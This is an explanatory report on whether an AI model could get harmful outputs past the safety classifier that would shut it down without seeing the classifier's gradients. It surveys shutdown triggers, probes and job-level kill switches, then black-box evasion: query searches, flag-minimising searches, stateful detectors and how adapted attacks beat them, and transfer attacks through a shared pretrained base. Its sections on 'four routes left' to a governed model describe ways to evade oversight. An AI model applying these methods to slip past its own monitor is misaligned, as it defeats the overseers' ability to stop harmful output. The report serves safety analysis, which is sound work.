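# Can an AI model evade the classifier that would shut it down without access to the classifier's gradients?

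## What a classifier-based shutdown trigger is and what the model can see of it

A safety classifier is a trained model that scores another AI model's input or output text for harm. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, mainly to keep users from getting dangerous help, for example with chemical or biological weapons. Some companies also run them on their own models during training and testing. The classifier raises a flag when a score passes a set threshold. The shutdown trigger is the rule that responds to a flag by stopping the governed model, which is the AI model whose outputs the classifier monitors.

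The shutdown trigger protects people only if the classifier flags harmful outputs. Trained classifiers make mistakes, and people have long deliberately looked for them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early demonstrations of attacks on spam filters to 2004. Most of that work concerns human attackers. Whether a model could get harmful outputs past the classifier that monitors it, without seeing the classifier's internals, depends first on how the trigger works and how much of it the model can observe.

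### From output to stop

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that scores a reply while the model is still writing it. After each token, a classifier uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system blocks any further text from reaching the user. The classifier is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that produces a number instead of a next token. Anthropic's researchers trained it further on examples that another model had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the "constitution" of the title).

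Let p(k) be the estimate after k tokens and τ the threshold. The trigger fires at the first k for which p(k) > τ. A harmful reply of T tokens therefore gets through only if p(k) stays at or below τ for every k from 1 to T, so the outcome depends on its highest score, not its average. This also means that a single stray spike can stop a harmless reply. To deal with such spikes, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained one of the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later Anthropic system, on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a flag needs sustained evidence.

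A flag may trigger further checks before anything is stopped. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A weighted sum of the two scores determines whether the reply is sent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a longer process for the company's research models. Small detectors run at every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators with more computing power, which page staff in the most serious cases. OpenAI expects the staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An early flag produces nothing that the governed model could notice in either system.

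### What the classifier takes as its input

An input classifier scores the user's prompt, and an output classifier scores the reply alone. Sharma and colleagues used one of each. An exchange classifier scores the reply together with the prompt, because some harmful replies look innocuous on their own. Cunningham and colleagues switched to an exchange classifier after testers found ways past the separate input and output classifiers. Their classifier scores the prompt first, then rescores the conversation after each new batch of tokens in the reply.

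A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier that takes a neural network's activations as its input. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the network processes text. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a way to measure a network without changing it. For activations h, the score is σ(w·h + b), where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes for Google's models, averages w·h over all the tokens to get one score for the whole text.

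Probes take little extra computation because they use activations the governed model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. They also found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and that pairing the probe with a separate classifier caught more than either did alone. To evade both, a governed model would have to produce an output that reads as harmless while its activations also score as harmless on the probe.

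It is less clear how far one can rely on that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, stresses that an accurate probe shows only a correlation, namely that some information can be recovered from the activations. A probe for harm may be detecting something that usually accompanies harmful text, and it would then fail when one occurs without the other. Having the activations also does not give the governed model access to the probe. The weights w are stored outside the model, and the probe can run without ever returning a score to it.

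### What stops, and what the model learns from it

The narrowest kind of shutdown cuts off a single reply. A broader kind halts a session, meaning one continuous stretch of work for one user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for models that work alone for hours or days. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user can let the work continue if the alarm proves false.

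A job, such as a training run or an evaluation, is larger still and may involve many sessions at once. OpenAI built a central switch for jobs, which according to OpenAI's *Control Room* halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), reports that the monitor sends the job's identifier to the switch, and the system refuses the job's next request for model output. The widest stop takes every copy of a model out of service. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from a Georgetown University research centre, point out that broader stops may cause more collateral damage.

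How much a trigger shuts down also affects what the model can learn from it. If a system cuts a reply short but lets the conversation continue, the model may see its own truncated reply on the next turn and could infer that something in it raised a flag. If the system ends the whole session or job, the model receives no further input and can make no further attempts in that run. It then learns nothing from the stop unless some record of it carries over into another run, for example through a shared file or later training.

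### Evading, disabling and late stops

Evasion is one of several ways a harmful output can reach its destination. In evasion, the classifier runs as intended but scores the output below the threshold and doesn't flag it, which is called a miss or false negative.

A stop can also fail after the classifier correctly flags an output. During testing, Sharma and colleagues saw what looked like a complete defeat of their system, but traced it to a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Disabling is a separate failure, in which someone or something switches the classifier off, blocks its messages or tampers with the trigger. Engineers guard against disabling with fail-safe designs. OpenAI, for example, built Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. These designs don't help when the classifier misses a harmful output, because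 the trigger can't distinguish that output from a harmless one.

NIST similarly separates evasion, which happens to a finished classifier in use, from poisoning, which corrupts a model or its training data beforehand. It also leaves attacks on the surrounding computer platform to ordinary cybersecurity. The question in this report is only about evasion.

### Why the threshold cannot simply come down

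Lowering the threshold would turn some misses into flags, but it would also cause more false alarms, which are flags on the harmless outputs that make up nearly all of what the model produces.

Take 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
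| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

Of the roughly 1,010 flags, 9.5 are correct, or 0.94%. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold, and the classifier then catches 99% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches 9.9 harmful exchanges instead of 9.5, but the number of harmless exchanges it wrongly stops rises from about 1,000 to about 10,000.

Computer security met this difficulty long before language models did. The original statement comes from Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, on software that searches a computer system's logs for break-ins. He imagined a small installation producing 1,000,000 log records a day, with two intrusions that touch ten records each, and applied Bayes' theorem:

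P(intrusion | alarm) = P(I)·P(A | I) / [P(I)·P(A | I) + P(not I)·P(A | not I)]

Here I stands for an intrusive record, A for an alarm, and P(I) is 20 in a million. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. For two thirds of alarms to be real, the same detector needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Axelsson doubted that real detectors could reach this rate while still catching a decent share of intrusions, and he expected that staff who kept meeting false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms. Harm is half as common among the exchanges in the table, which makes the problem harder. For half of the flags to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless exchange in 105,000.

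Designers therefore tend to start by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of several of their classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, then measured how much harm each caught. Their two-stage system can use a low threshold at the first stage, because a false alarm there uses some computing but no user notices it. In a trial on real traffic, the first stage sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, while the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Designers can also delay the response to a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later study of the same problem in computer security, analyses rules for how long to wait, since acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

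A false alarm also does more harm when it stops more of the system. If a classifier wrongly flags a thousand replies in a million, cutting those replies short is a nuisance, but shutting down every copy of the model each time would make the service almost unusable. A trigger for a wide stop therefore needs a higher threshold or further confirmation, and both make misses more likely.

The table's 95% detection rate is an average over the harmful examples used to test the classifier. If a governed model's harmful outputs came to be mostly ones the classifier scores low, the detection rate would fall while the false positive rate stayed at 0.1%. The operator could hardly tell from the number of flags. If the classifier missed all 10 harmful exchanges, the total would drop from about 1,010 to about 1,000, and chance alone would move it by around 30 in either direction.

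### What black-box access leaves open

Researchers sort evasion attempts by what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access has the classifier's architecture and its weights, the learned numbers that determine its scores. An attacker with black-box access sees at most the classifier's responses. NIST adds an intermediate category for partial knowledge, such as having data that resembles the classifier's training data. A model subject to a shutdown classifier may well fall into this category. In the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, for example, the larger classifier derives from Claude Haiku 4.5 and guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models come from the same developer, so the guarded model may have more in common with the classifier than an unrelated model would.

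White-box access is so useful because it supplies gradients. If an input x is a list of n numbers and s(x) is its score, the gradient of s at x is the direction in which a small change to x raises the score fastest, and the opposite direction lowers it fastest. Anyone with the weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, take a small step in the opposite direction, and repeat until the score is below the threshold.

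Without the weights, three situations remain, and they differ a great deal.

If the governed model could see scores, it could estimate the classifier's gradient by slightly changing one number in the input, submitting the result, noting how the score changed, and repeating this for every other number. Each submission whose response the model can observe is a query. For an input of n numbers, each estimate made this way takes n + 1 queries, or about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, though NIST lists several methods that need far fewer.

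If the model could see only whether it was stopped, it would usually learn nothing from small changes, because the decision stays the same until the score crosses the threshold. A search is still possible, as *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) showed for image classifiers. Its method starts from a heavily altered picture that the classifier already gets wrong, then shrinks the alteration step by step, keeping only the steps after which the classifier is still wrong. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that attacks of this type take up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, while NIST says that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. Either number is large for a model that a single flag may stop.

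If the model sees nothing of the classifier, it cannot use the classifier's responses to search for inputs that evade it, and can only work from what it already knows or from a substitute. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a comparison of attacks on image classifiers, treats this as a separate setting, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, finds inputs that fool it, and tries them on the target. The paper assumes that the attacker has the target's training data, which a model subject to the shutdown trigger would not ordinarily have.

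This comes largely from work on images, where an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount. Text is harder to attack because there is no word halfway between two others, as NIST notes, and an altered sentence must keep its meaning. The gradient may point to a spot that matches no word, so even an attacker with the weights has to try out candidates. Losing the gradient therefore probably sets an attacker back less in text than in images, though the search is more laborious to begin with.

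A governed model with black-box access thus has four routes left. The first is ordinary misses, which require no search because a classifier that catches 95% of harmful outputs lets about one in twenty through. The second is repeated attempts, which can work if the model, or a program around it, can observe which outputs get stopped and keep varying the rest. The third is transfer, where an input that fools one model also fools another, which would let the model find a weak spot without querying the real classifier. The fourth is selection during training, which requires no intention from the model. If developers reward outputs that go unflagged, training strengthens whatever habits the classifier misses, even though the model never sees a score.

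## Spam filters and image services: evasion by repeated queries

A spammer can test an email provider's filter by opening an account with that provider, sending messages to it and seeing which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many of these yes-or-no answers a spammer needs to get past the filter. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knew the filter perfectly, which is rare in practice.

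### The cheapest message that passes

Lowd and Meek describe a message as a list of n features, for instance whether each of n words occurs in it. The filter c either blocks a message x, written c(x) = 1, or passes it, written c(x) = 0. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any other message to learn its class. The attacker also has a cost function a(x), which measures how much worse x serves the purpose than the message the attacker would ideally send. For a spammer this could be the number of words added or disguised. The lowest cost at which anything gets through is the minimal adversarial cost:

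MAC = min a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0

An attack succeeds in their sense if it always finds a passing message whose cost is within a fixed factor of this minimum, and if the number of queries grows only polynomially with n and with the length of the filter's description. Polynomial means growing like n² or n³, rather than like 2ⁿ, which doubles with every added feature.

The cost function matters as much as the filter. The attacker already has a message that passes, and queries the filter only to find a passing message closer to the one it wanted to send. If all passing messages suited the attacker equally well, it would not need to query at all.

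Many spam filters of the time were linear. They multiplied each feature by a weight, added up the results and blocked the message if the sum exceeded a threshold. Lowd and Meek assigned a penalty to each change an attacker makes to a message. They proved that, when features can take any numerical value, an attacker can find an evasion with a penalty as close to the minimum as desired, using polynomially many queries. The attacker takes a message near the boundary between blocked and passed, and changes one feature until the filter's decision flips. The larger the change needed, the smaller that feature's weight. Repeating this for every feature gives all the weights relative to one another. The evasion with the smallest penalty then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of penalty.

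Words are harder, because a word is either present or absent. Deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Lowd and Meek's method doesn't need to decide this. It starts from the passing message and undoes every change that isn't needed to get past the filter, then looks for pairs of changes that a single other change could replace. When no such step is left, the message contains at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that all changes are weighted equally.

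Some filters would defeat any search of this kind. Suppose a filter passes only two of the 2ⁿ possible messages, and the attacker has the less useful one. Finding the other takes luck or a number of queries exponential in n. The guarantees therefore depend on the filter having a simple shape.

To test the method in practice, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. They ran the search 1,000 times for each filter with each of three lists of words that the attacker could add or remove.

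| Filter | Words the attacker could change | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 at random | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
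| Maximum entropy | 1,000 at random | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

More than half of the messages found were within 17% of the minimum cost. The table leaves out the runs in which the attacker never found a word that flipped the verdict (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and expected that an attacker who knew the field could use far fewer queries. They had also set both filters' thresholds low enough to block 10% of legitimate mail, a hundred times the false-alarm rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed their classifiers, but this did not protect the filters from an attacker with unlimited tries.

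### Why convexity keeps the number of queries down

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the result to the much larger family of classifiers for which either the flagged inputs or the passing inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set, which is true of a disc but not of a ring. The family includes linear filters, since a straight boundary has a convex set on each side, and detectors that pass whatever lies within a sphere around normal data.

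An example with two features shows how the search works. Suppose a filter flags every point (x, y) for which x + 2y < 11. The attacker would like to send (0, 0), but the filter flags it, so the attacker looks for a point that passes and is as close to (0, 0) as possible, measuring distance as |x| + |y|. The attacker does not know the rule, but knows that the flagged set is convex and that some point at distance 16 passes. The attacker next tries distance 8, halfway between 0 and 16. The points at that distance form a diamond around (0, 0), and the attacker queries its four corners.

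| Cost tried | Points queried | Answer | Cost of the cheapest passing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (8, 0), (−8, 0), (0, −8) | flagged | |
| 8 | (0, 8) | passes | at most 8 |
| 4 | (0, 4) | flagged | between 4 and 8 |
| 6 | (0, 6) | passes | between 4 and 6 |
| 5 | (0, 5) | flagged | between 5 and 6 |

After the first four queries, the attacker needs to test only one corner at each new cost. For example, the filter flags (0, 0) and (8, 0), so by convexity it also flags (4, 0), which lies on the line between them. The same reasoning covers the inside of the diamond. The point (2, 3) costs 5 and lies on the line between the flagged corners (5, 0) and (0, 5), so the filter flags it too. After seven queries, the attacker has a passing point that costs 6, when the true minimum is 5.5, and each further query halves the remaining gap.

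The attacker still doesn't know the boundary's slope or where it crosses the x-axis, except that the crossing is beyond 8. Reconstructing the boundary of a convex set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Nelson and colleagues avoid reconstructing it because the attacker needs only one good point.

With D features instead of two, the diamond has 2D corners, so a search that halves the range L times takes at most 2·D·L queries, or 20,000 for 1,000 features and ten halvings. A longer paper by the same group, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), also proves that when the flagged set is convex, no method can guarantee a near-minimal change with fewer than D queries in the worst case. When the passing set is convex instead, checking the corners isn't enough, because the diamond may touch that set along a side. The paper's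 method for that case samples points at random, and its queries grow roughly as D⁵, which is polynomial but comes to something like 10¹⁵ for 1,000 features.

The result also depends on how the attacker measures cost. If cost is ordinary straight-line distance, the diamond becomes a sphere, which has no corners to test. For a convex flagged set, getting within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum then takes at least

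α^((D−2)/2) queries in the worst case, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)

For 100 features and a tolerance of 10%, that is about 10³⁷ queries. An attacker, including Lowd and Meek's spammer, needs far fewer if a worse result is acceptable. All of these bounds are for finding the best evasion or nearly the best, and a model that needs only some harmful output to get through may not need one that good.

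Both groups assume that the classifier stays the same during the search and that a query has no consequence except adding to the count. Nelson and colleagues also let the attacker submit any point, although a real spammer can submit only points that correspond to an actual email, and they set aside whether the queries would give the attacker away. Lowd and Meek ended by asking whether knowledge of today's filter would help against one retrained tomorrow, and what an attacker could learn by observation alone when test queries are impractical. The last question matters most for a shutdown trigger, because a flagged query would end the search. In the two-feature example, the filter flags five of the seven queries, including the first.

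### Image classifiers that return only a decision

The guarantees above do not apply to neural networks in general, because their decision regions need not be convex. Attackers instead rely on the fact that a small enough piece of the decision boundary is usually close to flat.

An attacker who has found a point on the boundary can estimate the gradient there from yes-or-no answers. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, give the usual formula. Let x be the point on the boundary, u₁ to uₙ random directions, and δ a small step. Let φ be +1 for an input that the classifier does not flag and −1 for one that it flags. The estimate is

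g = (1/n) · Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) · uᵢ

The attacker reverses the directions that lead into the flagged region and averages them with those that lead out, so the result points roughly out of the region.

Over a few years, these attacks came to need far fewer queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, note that the original decision-only attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small alterations reliably, and that later methods cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. They ran five of the methods on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The median number of queries per photograph ranged from 328 to 9,731, depending on the method.

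They also counted how many of those queries a security system would have flagged. ImageNet has no harmful class, so they treated a query as flagged if the classifier still gave the photograph its original label, which the attacker was trying to change. At least half of every method's queries were flagged, and the share reached 84% for the original attack. The method that needed the fewest queries made 328, of which 244 were flagged.

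The standard methods get a high share of their queries flagged because of how they search. Binary search places each query where a flag and a pass are about equally likely, because an answer there removes the most uncertainty. The gradient estimate needs points on both sides of the classifier's decision boundary. The attacker therefore gets much of the information from flags.

### Storing queries to catch the search

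A search of this kind submits thousands of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence on that difference. Their detector stores each account's recent queries. A small neural network, the encoder E, turns every picture into 256 numbers, and its training makes pictures that look alike come out close together even after a slight shift or rotation. For each new picture x, the detector finds the 50 closest pictures in the store, x₁ to x₅₀, and averages their distances:

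d(x) = (1/50) · Σ ‖E(x) − E(xⱼ)‖

If the average falls below a threshold, the operator cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training pictures would raise an alarm if someone submitted them all in random order.

In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 very small pictures, the original decision-only attack always succeeded eventually, after 14,720 queries on average, but the detector caught it 288 times along the way. A method based on gradient estimates took 325,200 queries and was detected 6,377 times. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is almost as early as a rule based on 50 neighbours can act. An attacker who loses an account at each detection would need hundreds of accounts to alter one picture.

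Chen and colleagues then attacked their own defence with searches designed to look less repetitive. The best of these succeeded 76% of the time but still caused 97 detections for each success. They calculated that an attacker using a single account could avoid being caught by waiting for the stored queries to expire 97 times, which would take more than a year if the operator keeps queries for 100 hours. If the operator instead keeps the latest 10,000 queries, the attacker can replace them with random pictures. This would raise the bill from about $20 to about $1,500 at the prices Google then charged for image recognition.

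An attacker can also learn from account cancellations, since each one shows that a recent picture was too close to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues suggested delaying cancellations so that they reveal less. Suppose the operator cancels an account only when its number of queries reaches the next power of two. An account that makes up to 2²⁰ queries can then be cancelled at only 21 points, so the timing reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4, bits of information. But the attacker may get up to twice as many queries out of each account. An operator who wants to keep a governed model from learning the threshold faces the same trade-off, because a delayed stop lets more output through.

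The defence cannot detect an attack that involves no queries, such as one prepared on a related model. It also does not prevent ordinary errors. The classifier in these tests was 92% accurate, so an attacker who would accept any misclassified picture could expect to find one after about 13 random tries. The detector would not flag these tries because they are not repetitive.

Later designs addressed the weakness of counting by account. *Blacklight* (2020) points out that the earlier detector emptied its store after each detection and so caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, which means a persistent attacker with many accounts could still succeed. Blacklight compares each query with those of all users and rejects close matches, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. It looked very strong at first, as no attack succeeded in its developers' tests. They estimated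 that an attacker who waited for the store's daily reset would need about three years to finish the fastest attack.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, confirmed that the existing attacks failed against Blacklight. But when they adapted the attacks to the defences, success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100% against four systems, including Blacklight and the detector of Chen and colleagues. This works because an attacker who sees rejections can learn from them what the defence counts as similar.

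*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight still detected every run of nearly all the competing attacks, and 95% of the runs of the remaining one, but a variant of the paper's own attack got past it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that similarity is a poor signal where honest users also send similar inputs, such as successive stills from a security camera. It adds aměasure of how often an account submits inputs that leave the classifier nearly undecided between its two most likely classes. Such inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where an attacker's search makes many of its queries. The operator of a safety classifier could similarly watch for a run of outputs that score close to the threshold, even if the governed model never receives a score.

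Queries are harder to compare when they are text. An attacker can reword a request freely, so the defence has to compare meanings. Many honest users also ask a language model similar things, so the defence has to judge whether a group of similar requests is harmful. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, found that a defence of this kind cut the success rates of two existing automated attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but that adapted attacks reached up to 100%. Their defender saw only the stream of queries and had no account information, so a real operator would have more information to use. The attacker could also continue after every block and send up to 250,000 queries for one harmful request.

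Together, the defences reliably catch attackers who ignore them, but at best they delay attackers who study them, as long as being caught means only a rejected query or the loss of a cheap account.

### When a flagged query ends the search

Debenedetti and colleagues argued that researchers had been measuring the wrong thing by treating all queries as equal. They proposed to count

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

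where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged the number of flagged ones, c₀ the small cost of any query and c_flagged the much larger extra cost of a flag. Salmani and colleagues illustrate the difference with the social network X, which allows an account 2,400 posts a day but suspends it after about five to ten violations. If half of an attacker's posts raise a flag and the limit is ten, the account lasts for about 20 posts.

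An attacker can trigger fewer flags by making more queries. Debenedetti and colleagues took the idea from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with plenty of eggs would start halfway up the building and keep halving the range, but someone with only one has to start at the bottom and go up a floor at a time. An attacker can search a path of 1,000 small steps from a passing input to a flagged one in the same two ways. Halving finds the boundary in about ten queries, of which around five raise flags. Going step by step from the passing end can take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one raises a flag.

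Salmani and colleagues worked out the best compromise between these two methods. If a pass counts as 1 against the attacker and a flag counts as c, the attacker should split the remaining range in the ratio 1 to c, with the short part on the passing side. This is ordinary halving when c = 1 and becomes the one-step walk as c grows without limit. The expected total is of the order of c · log(1/τ) / log(c + 1), where τ is the length of one step as a fraction of the path, compared with c · log(1/τ) for halving. In their tests with c = 1,000, the total for halving was about 2.5 times the total for the compromise.

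These savings have been small compared with what an attacker would need to evade a strict trigger. The methods of Debenedetti and colleagues reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The attack that drew the fewest flags started at 244 per picture, and a reduction of a little over twofold left roughly 100. One of their variants needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries in return. Salmani and colleagues estimated that such a method needs about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X, the attacker would lose about ten accounts to the flags and need about 400 more because of the daily limit on posts.

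A trigger that permanently stops the attacker at the first flag is more restrictive than any of these conditions. The attacker can't estimate a gradient, because that takes many answers of both kinds, flagged and passed. The one flag can locate a single point on the boundary along one path, but by then the attacker has been stopped and can't use it. An attacker that starts with harmless outputs and makes each one slightly more harmful could still stop early and keep the outputs that passed, provided it can tell which ones did. How much harm this allows depends on the path, which the attacker has to choose without having seen any flags.

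If a shutdown ends only one session and other sessions can learn of it, the effort of the search can be measured by the number of sessions lost, much as Chen and colleagues counted accounts. If the shutdown applies to every copy of the model, the attacker has to know a weak spot in the classifier before making the first query. It might learn of one by practicing on a related model, and a store of past queries would not include that practice.

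## Image classifiers built on the same pretrained model

Practising on a related model helps an attacker only if inputs that fool the related model also fool the real classifier, which is called transfer. Researchers have studied transfer mostly on image classifiers. In a typical experiment, the attacker has full access to one model, the source, and uses its gradients to compute a small change to an image. The attacker then submits the changed image to another model, the target, whose weights and gradients it has never seen.

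### First reports

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported transfer, in which image changes computed to fool one network also fool another. They trained neural networks on two sets of handwritten digits with no pictures in common. Changes computed on a network from one set caused networks from the other to misread 5–8% of the digits, while random noise caused errors on 2–3%. Enlarging the computed changes raised the error rate to 22–50%.

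Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether pictures changed to fool one model also fool models of a different kind. They split a set of digit pictures into five parts and trained one model on each part with each of five techniques. At least 49% of the pictures changed to fool one neural network also fooled another. The figure was more than 94% between two logistic regressions, which are simple models with straight decision boundaries. Transfer between techniques varied more widely. A neural network misread between 0.82% and 38.27% of the pictures made for other kinds of model, and a decision tree misread between 47.20% and 89.29%. Having five different models vote gave only partial protection, since 44.14% of the pictures made for the logistic regression still fooled the vote. In the tests within one technique, the attacker could change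 each pixel by up to 30% of the full brightness range, compared with about 2–6% in most of the later experiments below.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They trained a substitute model on the services' outputs for 800 queries, then used it to compute changes to pictures that would fool the hosted classifiers. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered pictures, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. An AI model that is stopped at its first flag could not collect 800 outputs, so it would need a substitute that already resembles the classifier. A model built on the same pretrained model might be similar enough.

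### Why one change fools two models

An image transfers if the change carries it across the decision boundary of both models. How likely this is depends on how well their gradients line up. Let s_T be the target's score, and let g_S and g_T be the gradients of the source and the target at image x. The attacker moves the image a distance ε against the source's gradient, to x′ = x − ε·g_S/‖g_S‖. For a small step, the target's score becomes

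s_T(x′) ≈ s_T(x) − ε·‖g_T‖·cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If cos θ = 1, the source's gradient is as good as the target's own. If cos θ = 0.25, the attacker needs a change four times as large for the same effect. A random direction does far worse. For a colour image of about 150,000 numbers, cos θ is typically around 0.003, which is why noise has so little effect. The two models therefore don't have to be very similar for transfer to work much better than noise.

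The usual explanation for this alignment is that classifiers learn features that predict the right answer but are fragile. For instance, a fine texture may reliably indicate a certain animal in the training photographs, but a change too small for a person to notice can erase it. Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same features because these help with the task. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes transfer as inherent to models that learn such features, and suggests it would be impossible between models that had learned distinct, robust ones.

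*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) adds that even models of different types learn decision boundaries that lie close together, so a change that pushes an image far enough past one boundary will probably push it past the other. But the paper also constructs a version of the digits data on which a linear and a quadratic model are both accurate and easy to fool, yet the changes that fool one don't fool the other.

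### What the shared base gives away

Developers usually build an image classifier by starting from a pretrained model, or base, trained on a large general collection of images, and adapting it to their own task. They can keep the base fixed and train only new last layers, or continue training all the weights. Many bases are public, so an attacker may know which base a target classifier uses without knowing anything else about the classifier.

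In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a shared pretrained model helps an attacker. They built 352 classifiers from 21 families of pretrained models, using four datasets that ranged from everyday objects to pet breeds and flowers. They also varied whether they retrained the base model and whether they added one new layer or three. Each classifier served as a target for attacks developed on other classifiers with the same base, for a total of about 20,000 comparisons.

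The siblings represented models that attackers could build if they knew the base and had guessed some of the other details. Guessing wrong about whether the developer had retrained the whole target weakened the attack most, followed by guessing wrong about the dataset. The number of new layers mattered least. If the developer had trained only new last layers, attacks from siblings worked nearly as well as a direct attack using the target's own gradients. If the developer had retrained the whole target, transfer from siblings fell sharply, and knowing more about the training hardly helped.

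Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that uses nothing except the base B. For each image, the base produces a list of numbers, B(x), which the later layers use to classify it. The attack looks for a changed image x′ that makes

1 − cos(B(x), B(x′))

as large as possible. It computes the gradient of this quantity, takes a small step, trims any pixel that has changed by more than the permitted amount, and repeats. It needs no knowledge of the target's task or even of its list of classes. The later layers receive numbers that no longer resemble those of the original image, so they are likely to give a wrong answer.

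The base-only attack did better than almost all the attacks from siblings, and Arakelyan and colleagues report that it remained effective even against fully retrained targets. They do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a sibling's gradient points across the sibling's own decision boundaries, which retraining moves, while the base-only attack disturbs the whole representation.

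A further test compared the base-only attacker with one who knew every detail of the target's training except the weights. To simulate the second attacker, the researchers trained near-copies of the targets that differed only in batch size, the number of images processed per training step. The base alone was about as useful as the near-copies, and on average slightly more useful. The near-copies also started from the same base, so the test shows that training details add little for an attacker who has the base, but not how much they would help without it. The test covered only one of the bases.

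The study's absolute success rates are hard to interpret because it counts every wrong answer from the target as a success, including answers that were wrong before the attack. For the five models pretrained to colour in black-and-white pictures, the average transfer rate was 88–90% on a dataset with ten classes and 98–99% on one with a hundred. Random guessing would be wrong 90% and 99% of the time, so these classifiers may have been poor before the attack. For the other 16 pretrained models, the averages were 48–63% and 64–85%.

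Arakelyan and colleagues also say that their attack beats a strong query-based attack with a sizeable budget. But they allowed the query-based attack only 10 queries per image, although they say such attacks usually need 1,000 to 100,000. The comparison shows only that access to the pretrained model helps an attacker more than 10 queries per image do. This may still be the relevant comparison when a single flag shuts a model down, because the model will rarely get even 10 queries.

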